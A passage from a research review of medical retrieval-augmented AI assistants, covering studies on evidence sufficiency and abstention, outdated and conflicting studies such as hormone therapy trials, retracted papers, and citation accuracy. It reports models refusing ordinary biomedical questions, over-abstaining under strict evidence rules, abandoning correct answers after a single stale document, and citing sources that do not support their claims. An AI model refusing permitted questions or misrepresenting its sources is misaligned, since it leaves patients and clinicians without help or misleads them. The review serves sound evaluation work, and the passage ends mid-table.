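Finally, weaker models had more to gain. The guideline raised Mistral Small's accuracy by 0.94 points on the five-point scale, but GPT-5's by only 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.66. The general models in the AboutHerbsAI study were already old when the researchers selected them in April 2025, and current ones might narrow AboutHerbsAI's lead.

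Developers could probably keep some of the advantage in a larger library by identifying the drug first and searching only documents about it. A single specialised source would not be enough for most questions about long-term use. Someone who expects to take amiodarone for ten years also needs to know that it can damage the lungs and the thyroid, which a reference work on the liver is unlikely to cover.

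## Recognising that the evidence is insufficient

When a search returns nothing that settles the question, an assistant can still protect the reader by recognising this and saying so. Retrieved text is sufficient evidence if it contains enough to settle the question. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient.

Text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave its name to the error code for a missing web page. A passage explaining that the code appears when somebody mistypes an address is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

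### The "sufficient context" test

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a test. Retrieved text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

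This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an assistant could run it before replying. The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, gave the same label for 93% of them when given instructions and one worked example. The researchers then used the model to label larger sets of general-knowledge questions.

Text can pass the sufficiency test and still be wrong. The magazine columnist who "wouldn't worry" about taking heartburn drugs for ten years gives a plausible answer to the question about ten years' use, so the column would arguably pass. An assistant would need a separate check on the quality of the source.

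Retrieved text made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without a search and 52% with one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is welcome, because a search often supplies the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text.

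*ClinTraceBench* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested four models on 1,500 questions that the patient records couldn't answer. The models abstained 88% to 99% of the time when they saw only the latest visit, but 70% to 91% of the time when they saw the whole history.

An assistant that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would also discard many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested were right 35% to 62% of the time despite insufficient text, because they had learned the answer in training, filled a gap in the text or guessed correctly. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. This raised the proportion of correct answers among those the system gave by 2% to 10%.

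Li, Shung and Stadie (2026, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*) treat the sufficiency of evidence as a matter of degree that varies between models. They gave models a patient's history with different combinations of examination findings, scans and test results. They measured how often each model reached the right diagnosis from each combination, then trained it to predict that success rate before answering. Models that answered only when the predicted rate was high gave fewer wrong answers than with the other methods they tried.

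That is a good way to decide whether a model needs another test result. It is less suitable for a doctor checking advice about a drug, because the evidence counts as sufficient if the model already has the right answer from training, even when the retrieved text doesn't support it. The doctor needs the stricter standard, which is based only on the retrieved text.

### Text that is true and relevant but too general

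*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies a kind of insufficient text that is easy to mistake for an answer. Its main example is the question "What disease does lovastatin treat?", whose expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited excess of fat in the blood. The retriever finds a passage stating that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia. This is true and rules out answers such as asthma, but it doesn't show which form of hyperlipidemia the question is about.

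The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions from PrimeKG, the database they also used in the LABEL study. Each question asked which disease a drug treats, or which disease it must not be given for. The answer options were five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The page about the drug named the exact disease for 300 questions, only its family for 256, and neither for 300.

Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered every question with and without the page. The main analysis kept the 481 questions whose wrong options were all closely related to the right answer. In the table, precision is the share of answers given that were correct.

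| What the page names | Qwen2.5-7B abstained | OLMo 2 7B abstained | Granite 3.1 8B abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact disease | 24.5% | 7.5% | 19.8% | 84–95% |
| Only its family | 55.3% | 18.1% | 43.3% | 45–59% |
| Neither | 83.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 56–85% |

Precision was bound to fall once the page no longer contained the answer. The more worrying result is that the models kept answering. They also abstained less on the family-only questions before reading anything, so the researchers compared each question with itself. A page that named neither raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while a family-only page raised it by only 14.7:

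14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 points

The 95% interval for this difference runs from −20.3 to −7.5. About half of the extra answers were wrong. OLMo 2 and Granite account for nearly all of the effect, because Qwen2.5-7B showed a difference of only 1.1 points.

To test whether the family name itself was the cause, the researchers edited the pages for 130 questions where the page had named the exact disease. In one version they replaced the disease with its family, so that "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". In the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer, and the question and options stayed the same. The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted. This time all three showed the effect, including Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained on 43.8% of questions with the family name and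 70.0% with the sentences deleted.

The edit is strong evidence of the cause but weaker evidence of harm. Compared with deleting the sentences, the family name raised correct answers by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.1. This balance may be too favourable, because a family name helps to rule out the unrelated diseases listed as wrong options in some of these questions, and patients' questions don't come with options.

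When Rayeed and colleagues removed the answer options from 120 questions, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the disease family, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers named the family. They count this as another form of the same fault, which seems harsh. "Hyperlipidemia" is a true and useful answer to a doctor who asks what lovastatin treats, and it would mislead only someone who needed to know about one particular form.

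The answer key was sometimes too narrow as well. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, PrimeKG's answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the page mentioned only pneumonia. Two models chose Legionnaires' disease, which doctors treat with moxifloxacin, but the test counted it as wrong because the database doesn't list it.

### Why the obvious repairs failed

One fix is to let the assistant answer only when the model gives its answer a high probability. This works only if right answers usually get higher probabilities than wrong ones. When the researchers compared a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability 73% to 87% of the time on exact pages, but only 59% to 72% of the time on family-only pages. Chance would give 50%. On family-only pages, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.99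 and its right answers 0.98.

A larger model didn't help much either. Precision on family-only pages rose from 38.1% with the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 59.4% with the 7-billion-parameter version, and was 58.4% with the 14-billion-parameter one.

The third repair was an instruction to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category. It raised abstention by 15.2 points on such pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that contained the exact answer, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. OLMo 2 abstained more often whatever the page contained, and Granite's answers hardly changed.

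All of these models are small. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models, including leading ones of the time, on questions outside medicine. They altered texts and questions so that the text no longer supported an answer, and asked each model to refuse and give the right reason. The best model did this 73.0% of the time with a single text, and none exceeded 47.4% with several. Models did worst when the text had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. They often wrongly gave "missing information" as the reason, a mild mistake because they still declined to answer.

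Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one point. Some training methods helped more, so newer models may do better. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed key details from medical exam questions and found that larger models weren't consistently better at abstaining. Adding an explicit option to abstain had more effect, although the models in the CLADE study already had that option and still guessed.

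Rayeed and colleagues also tried looking up the missing detail in an ontology, which groups specific diseases into broader families. They used 410 facts for which the text named only the family. If someone supplied the right family, the ontology's list of diseases in that family contained the answer 98.5% of the time. The list typically had 14 diseases.

Finding the right family was much harder, because an article about a drug also names families of diseases that are side effects or other uses. When software collected every family on the page, it recovered a correct disease for only 10.0% of the facts. Having Qwen2.5-7B choose one family raised this to 26.8%. The system reached that figure by picking the disease with the most PubMed abstracts, regardless of the drug. This is a reasonable way to guess in a test, but the number of abstracts about a disease is not evidence that a drug treats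 it.

In the LABEL study, Rayeed and colleagues sketch an assistant that would check whether a passage names the exact condition, only its family, or neither. It would cite the passage in the first case, look up the family's members in the second, and abstain in the third. The later results suggest that current models can't be relied on to make that check on their own.

### When the evidence covers too short a time

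The CLADE study tested names of diseases, but the same problem could arise with lengths of time. Suppose someone asks about taking a drug for ten years, and the retriever finds the sentence "Long-term treatment was well tolerated" from a one-year trial. A model may take the sentence as an answer because "long-term" covers both one year and ten, much as "hyperlipidemia" covers several diseases.

If the passage does give the length of the trial, the model can in principle detect that one year of evidence is not enough to answer a question about ten. It still has to make that comparison and avoid drawing conclusions about the other nine years, for which an ontology can't supply the missing evidence.

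Nobody seems to have measured how often models use short studies to answer questions about long-term use. The closest test is *Before You Continue* (2026), which examines whether assistants take account of time when they give safety advice in a conversation. Models often answered questions about a duration correctly but failed to apply the relevant rule when advising the user. Stating the timing outright only partly fixed this. The test covers the timing of events in the conversation, not the length of studies, but it makes it plausible that a model could correctly report that a trial lasted one year and still reassure someone who plans to take the drug for ten.

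Researchers could test whether a model recognises insufficient evidence by adapting the page edits from the CLADE study. They could make three versions of a trial abstract, identical except that one states a follow-up of ten years, one states a follow-up of one year and one omits it, and ask about ten years of use each time. A careful model would answer from the first version and qualify its answer or decline to answer on the other two.

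### What abstaining costs

Whether an assistant should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a right answer does a patient an amount of good B, a wrong one does an amount of harm H, and abstaining does neither. If the answer is right with probability p, answering is better on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. On family-only pages, where precision is about 50%, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. That is unlikely when the question is who must not take a drug.

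The formula treats abstaining as harmless, but a patient who gets no answer may stop a drug they need or ask a worse source. An assistant that abstains too readily is also of little use. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that the model best at declining tended to decline even when the evidence was sufficient.

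By default, models seldom refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that the highest rate of outright refusal to open-ended questions among four models was 0.44%. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, measured the effects of prompting models to be more cautious. Four recent models each answered 300 clinical questions, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that required them to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a firm conclusion if it wasn't. An AI judge marked an answer as overconfident if it gave a firm diagnosis or treatment on inadequate information without making the uncertainty clear or asking for what was missing. The last column comes from separate cases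 with complete information.

| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt | Overconfident, cautious prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

Overall, overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, and correct diagnoses in the complete cases fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. Gemini accounts for most of the second fall. If the four models counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points instead of 30, so Gemini must have supplied a large share of the cases. GPT-5.5 became more cautious while losing almost no correct diagnoses.

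The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Overconfidence fell by 24.7 points according to the first AI judge but by 13.1 according to a second, and physicians who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the second. The questions were mostly about diagnosis and treatment in individual cases, so the drawbacks could differ for questions about a drug's long-term effects.

*Confident but unsupported*, a study of drug-induced liver damage, shows how requiring direct evidence can fail with medicines. For drugs on which the researchers' files contained no direct evidence, five models answering from training abstained in only 5.3% to 33.3% of cases. Under a rule that required such evidence, they abstained every time, even for drugs already known to harm the liver. A patient with liver disease who asked about one of those drugs would have received no warning. The assistant should have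 searched further, or stated the known risk and said that the supplied documents didn't cover it.

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, researchers asked four models to give the medical probability that words such as "common" express. The models declined 31% to 94% of the time. They declined more often when the condition was severe or the question sounded anxious, although the words meant the same thing.

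Assistants also refuse some questions because of their subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on each of five biomedical tests, often questions about basic science such as how drugs act on receptors. A reader could easily take such a refusal to mean that the evidence is uncertain. An assistant should make clear whether it won't discuss a subject or couldn't find enough evidence.

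### What a useful partial answer would say

An assistant can often give a partial answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim or question into its smallest conditions and checks each against the evidence. On two sets of questions, choosing when to answer improved reliability more than changing the model did. The ten-year question has at least three conditions: the drug, the kind of person taking it, and the ten years of use. The pantoprazole trial fits the drug well and fits some readers, but it does not meet the ten-year condition.

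A partial answer could report what the trial found and where its evidence stops:

"The largest placebo-controlled trial of a drug like omeprazole lasted about three years. It found slightly more gut infections and no clear increase in dementia. This search found no trial lasting ten years, and studies of health records have conflicting results on dementia. The search covered PubMed abstracts and the US label on 1 December 2026, but not full papers or European safety notices. It's worth asking your doctor whether you still need the drug, and it's best not to stop it suddenly."

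This answer takes about 75 words, gives the reader something to act on and shows a doctor where to look next. The cautious prompt that Afrasyab tested encourages such answers, and it raised the share containing a request for missing information from 10.6% to 63.8%. For the heartburn question, it would help if the assistant asked why the person takes the drug, since stopping is riskier for someone who has had a bleeding ulcer.

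The assistant should also claim no more than its search supports. After reading the top 16 passages, it can say "this search found no trial lasting ten years", but saying "no such trial exists" would require a much more thorough search. The list of sources and the date should come from the software's record of the search, because a model's description of its own search is unreliable.

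## Studies that conflict or have been overturned

Sometimes most of the evidence a search finds supports a view that doctors have since abandoned. In a medical reversal, researchers test an accepted treatment more rigorously and find it no better than what it replaced, or worse. Knapp's article in Sensible Medicine cites an estimate that about 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported reversals. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) cites findings that 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time, though many of those changes are presumably milder than reversals.

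### Why the older view can win the search

Knapp's example is the stent, a tube that holds open a blocked coronary artery. Doctors gave stents to patients with stable chest pain for years before the COURAGE trial challenged the practice in 2007. Just after that trial, a search that ranked papers by topic alone would have found far more papers in favour of stents than against them.

Suppose a library has 30 passages that support the old view and five that report its reversal, and all 35 fit the question equally well. If the retriever picks five, the chance that it misses every new passage is:

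(30/35) × (29/34) × (28/33) × (27/32) × (26/31) = 0.44

If it picks 16 passages, the chance falls to 4%, but the model still receives, on average, about 14 old passages and two new ones. A model that gives the answer most passages support will repeat the old view.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that models tend to prefer answers backed by better-cited studies, even after allowing for publication year. This preference can favor refuted studies, because they keep their citations, including those from the papers that refuted them.

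### Hormone therapy and the heart

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that the ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take a progestogen too, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining.

In 1991, the Nurses' Health Study reported that, among 48,470 postmenopausal American nurses, those taking oestrogen had 44% less major coronary disease than those who had never taken it. A year later, the American College of Physicians advised that women at increased risk of coronary disease were likely to benefit from hormones. But the study was observational, and women who chose hormones tended to be healthier to begin with.

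The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), which the US government funded, ran two placebo-controlled trials in women aged 50 to 79. One tested oestrogen plus progestogen in 16,608 women, and researchers stopped it in 2002 after an average of 5.2 years. The other tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, and researchers stopped it in 2004. The table gives cases per 10,000 women per year.

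| Outcome | Oestrogen plus progestogen | Placebo | Oestrogen alone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 49 | 54 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 44 | 32 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 11 | 17 |

The combined treatment led to about seven extra cases of coronary disease and eight of breast cancer per 10,000 women per year, and prevented about five hip fractures. The lower rates of heart disease and breast cancer with oestrogen alone could have been due to chance. In 2003, a related study of women aged 65 and over reported that the combined treatment raised the rate of probable dementia from 22 to 45 per 10,000 women per year.

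The women in the trials were about 63 on average when they joined, and many were more than ten years past menopause. In 2007, WHI researchers pooled the two trials and grouped the women by time since menopause. Compared with women on placebo, hormone users had six fewer cases of coronary disease per 10,000 a year if they were less than ten years past menopause, and 17 more if they were at least 20 years past it. The first figure could easily be due to chance, but the trend across the groups is less likely to be. After 18 years, 27.1% of the women assigned to hormones had died, compared with 27.6% of those on placebo.

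US labels changed much later. Hormone products had carried boxed warnings, the most serious kind, since 2003, according to *The HRT Boomerang* (Dopico, 2026). In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove them, following an expert panel's recommendation, according to *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (Eglovitch, 2025). In February 2026 it approved new labels for six products, which removed heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning. It revised the labels of three menopause patches on 30 October, according to *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (EconoTimes, 2026).

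Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the revised labels. According to The Medical Letter, oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Labels for whole-body products will also include WHI results for women aged 50 to 59 and a recommendation to consider treatment for hot flashes before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale health services researcher cited by EconoTimes, warns that such broad label changes could make potential harms less visible.

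A search on whether hormone therapy protects the heart can return a 1991 paper that supports the idea, a 2002 paper that contradicts it, and a 2007 paper suggesting that the effect may depend on when a woman starts treatment. Relying on the newest document wouldn't settle the matter. A 72-year-old who read only that the FDA had removed a warning might think researchers had refuted the trials, but the trial results still apply to women who start at her age.

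### What Javadi and colleagues measured

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle conflicting abstracts. They took 1,476 medicines from the Australian regulator's consumer leaflets and asked six questions about each, covering uses, warnings before use, interactions, dosage, advice during treatment and side effects. The leaflets served as the reference answers. They then searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and found at least one for 1,074 of the medicines.

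Each question had a pool of up to 20 abstracts. Software compared each pair of abstracts sentence by sentence and kept only sentence pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, to limit the comparison to statements about similar things. A second program, trained on medical text, estimated the probability that one sentence in a pair contradicted the other. The highest probability became the score for those two abstracts. An abstract's overall score was the average of its scores against the rest of the pool, so one that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 against three others would get 0.6.

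One misjudged pair of sentences is enough to give two abstracts a high score. The program might classify "Hormones reduced heart disease in women under 60" and "hormones increased heart disease in women over 70" as contradictory, although both could be true. Longer abstracts give the program more pairs to misjudge, which may partly explain why scores rose after 2000. Javadi and colleagues attribute the rise to the growth of research and the overturning of earlier views.

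Five open models answered questions using five abstracts at a time, which were either the best-ranked, the most contradictory or the least contradictory in the pool. The researchers scored the answers mainly by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. They report that ROUGE-1 scores fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the best-ranked ones.

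The paper's own table shows a smaller fall. Average overlap was 0.131 with the best-ranked abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory, a total drop of about 13%. About three-quarters of that drop came from switching from the best-ranked to the least contradictory abstracts, so losing the best-ranked abstracts seems to have mattered more than the contradictions did.

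Word overlap is also a weak measure of medical correctness. "Hormone therapy lowers the risk of heart attack" would score 0.875 against "Hormone therapy raises the risk of heart attack", because seven of its eight words match, even though it states the opposite. "Women taking these tablets had more coronary events" agrees with the second sentence but would score zero against it, because they share no words. The leaflets use plain language and the abstracts use technical terms, which helps to explain why even the best model scored only 0.163.

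In this study, contradictions cut word overlap by up to 20%, but Knapp cites the figure as a drop in accuracy. The study also does not show that old papers crowd out new ones, because the researchers spread each pool of abstracts across publication years and then ranked newer abstracts higher.

### One outdated document can be enough

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested the effect of outdated evidence more directly. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. They asked each model a question without a search and, if it answered correctly, asked again with one outdated document.

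When shown a document but not told to trust it, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over what they already knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many assistants are similarly instructed to answer from retrieved passages. Larger models were no safer. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right on its own after it was given an outdated document.

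The test is harsher than most real searches, because each document was a single line of outdated advice and nothing contradicted it. But a model would be in much the same position if its retriever missed every new passage. The models also followed up-to-date documents almost every time, so developers can't solve the problem by training them to rely less on what they retrieve.

Models can also recognise that a guideline has changed but apply the change only partly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%, according to an AI judge. Common faults included leaving out a critical condition and misstating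 how strong the recommendation was. For example, a model might correctly report that guidelines now favour hormone therapy for hot flashes but leave out the advice about age.

Two clinicians reviewed a sample of answers from a small model. Of the 144 answers that didn't fully apply the change, they judged only 61 clinically incorrect.

### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

In a systematic review, researchers look for all the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine the results. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2025). Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

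The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", because they tended to commit to a definite effect. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when each study pointed to the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. The latter can happen when several small trials each report a benefit but the reviewers judge them all too weak to trust.

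Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards poor studies. That fits the results, but they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed with the review, and it may have misread some of the studies it classed as disagreeing. The models also saw only the abstract for about two-thirds of the studies.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, ran a similar test with 81 meta-analyses, which statistically combine results from several studies. Even with ideal retrieval, the best model scored 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers supplied false evidence, every model used it to write a coherent but false conclusion.

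Newer systems search for studies on their own. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared these systems' answers with 268 recent Cochrane reviews. The score, F1, combines how much of an answer the review supports with how much of the review's conclusion the answer covers, and a perfect answer scores 1. The best system in the main test, o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could find the finished review online and 0.337 when the researchers blocked access to the review. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the review blocked.

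In real use an assistant should find the finished review, so the blocked test applies mainly to questions that nobody has reviewed recently. The researchers also read 20 logs of the systems' work. In 18 they found faults in how the system combined the evidence, such as overstating its certainty, and in only six did they find faults in how it found or chose sources. A better search would therefore leave many of the errors in place.

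### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously wrong, but copies stay online and in databases. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Working offline, the models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They produced only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

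An assistant that searches could check whether a paper has been retracted. *MIT Technology Review* tested four research tools in 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. The questions made those papers unusually likely to come up, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Consensus then added retraction data to its search, and it cited five of the papers when the magazine repeated the test two months later. Checking for retractions is one of the easier fixes because public databases list them, but it doesn't help with the Nurses' Health Study, which reported its results honestly and hasn't been retracted.

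### Do the proposed remedies work?

Knapp proposes giving more weight to recent papers and better-designed studies, and telling readers when a finding has been overturned and what the evidence is on both sides. Researchers have tested some related fixes.

| Repair | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank recent documents higher | Ahmed and colleagues, two models, medicine and law | Correct answers lost to outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points |
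| State when the old advice stopped applying | Ahmed and colleagues, two large models, 50 changes | Models switched to the current answer in 47 to 50 cases, against 6 or 7 with dates alone |
| Tell the model to put revised guidance first | Zeng and colleagues, one small model | Answers keeping outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, with no clear gain in full use of the change |
| Tell the model to grade each study | Polzak and colleagues, MedEvidence | Models still did worse when studies disagreed with the review |

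Stating when advice lapsed had by far the largest effect, at least in large models. Someone has to record that date, however, and hormone therapy has no single date. Doctors stopped prescribing it to prevent heart disease but continued to prescribe it for hot flashes. Penn State's *The Medical Minute* (2026) reports that new guidelines from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommend it as a first-line treatment for hot flashes. A label such as "superseded in 2002" would therefore be wrong for that use, though correct for preventing heart disease.

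Ranking by date is simpler, but the benefit nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. Ranking by study design would have put the WHI trials above the Nurses' Health Study. But observational studies may be the only evidence of harms that take ten years to appear, and a strict preference for trials would hide that evidence.

Guidelines are a sensible first source because they already contain a panel's judgement of conflicting studies. They can still be wrong. The American College of Physicians gave mistaken advice about the heart in 1992, and an assistant that preferred guidelines would have repeated it until the College revised it.

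The OpenEvidence chatbot's reply to Knapp's article also described the product as putting guidelines first and telling users when published findings conflict. In an outside test by Jung and colleagues, OpenEvidence scored 0.522, compared with 0.384 for Google's AI Overviews. However, 50.8% of its answers contradicted the Cochrane review at least once, even though it had access to the review. That share is uncertain because two doctors who labelled a sample of statements as supported, unsupported or contradicted agreed on only 69% of them. The test also doesn't show which part of the product caused the contradictions.

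Showing disagreement carries its own risk. If an assistant reports that "studies conflict" on hormones and the heart, the reader may give 30 observational papers the same standing as two large trials. The answer needs to explain why the studies differ:

"Older observational studies found less heart disease in women taking hormones, probably in part because those women were already healthier. Two large trials found no overall protection, and oestrogen with a progestogen led to about seven extra cases per 10,000 women a year. About two-thirds of the women in the trials were 60 or older. The trials found no clear increase in heart disease among women within ten years of menopause."

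## What a citation shows and what it does not

An assistant would normally attach citations to an answer like the one above about hormones. Citations don't prove that the answer is sound, though a reader may think they do, and a check that catches one fault in a citation can miss others. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user means to do.

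Citations about a medicine are "adequate" if each one points to the original source, each source is good evidence, and together they represent what researchers have found. The table gives an invented example of each kind of failure, using PPIs and dementia.

| Question | Citation that fails |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A ten-year trial of omeprazole that nobody ran |
| Does it support the sentence? | The three-year pantoprazole trial, cited for "PPIs are safe for ten years" |
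| Is it the original source? | A university's press release, cited for the trial's results |
| Is it good evidence? | A magazine column that calls long use harmless |
| Do the citations together represent the evidence? | Two sound studies that found no clear increase in dementia, without a third that found one |

The last failure is the hardest to see. Suppose an assistant answers the ten-year question with "A placebo-controlled trial of 17,598 people found no clear increase in dementia with pantoprazole, and a study of 18,934 older people found none among PPI users." It cites Moayyedi and colleagues for the first claim and Mehta and colleagues for the second. Both papers exist, are original reports, and support the claims they are cited for. They are also among the better studies on the subject.

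The answer leaves out the American study in which people who had taken PPIs for more than 4.4 years had a 33% higher risk. That study has its own weaknesses, but it covers a length of use closer to ten years than the trial does. A reader who read both cited sources in full would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots often invented references. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* reports that researchers could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references from a tool built on GPT-4. Newer models invent fewer. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions were fabricated. Only 49% were correct in every detail, though, and 37% had the wrong PubMed number, which would send a reader to a different paper or to none.

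Tools that search a library of real papers should be much less likely to invent one. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned, about 33 per prompt. They confirmed no reference as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. By the rule of three, the true rate of fabrication is probably below about 6 in 10,000, though the real bound is looser because citations in the same answer aren't independent. In a smaller study on surgery for a birth defect of the penis, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable, compared with 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o, which mostly mentioned guidelines too vaguely to look up.

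Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, as they acknowledge. Their result would have been the same if the tool had attached every reference to the wrong sentence. They also found that most references were recent and came from high-impact journals, whose papers other researchers cite often. That is mildly reassuring about quality, but the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a high-impact journal, published the 1991 report from the Nurses' Health Study that made hormones look good for the heart.

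A *JAMA* editorial accompanied October's study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial warns that a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

The best-known test of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. Their software splits a model's answer into statements, and a language model judges whether the cited web pages support each one. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

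Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported the same figure for an earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-4 with retrieval. A single unsupported statement means an answer is not fully supported, so the rate is higher for answers than for statements. An unsupported statement may still be true if the model learned it in training and then cited a page that doesn't contain it.

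Some evidence suggests that models work this way. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a retrieval-augmented model. They found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Agnoli and colleagues suspected something similar of Google's summaries.

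*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a stricter standard. Fourteen models had to answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and back every claim with an exact quote. Software checked that each quote appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quote alone supported everything in the claim, so that a doctor could verify it without opening another document. The table shows five of the models. Each figure is a share of all the claims that model made.

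| Model | Claim has an exact quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Fully supported by the quote or by text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
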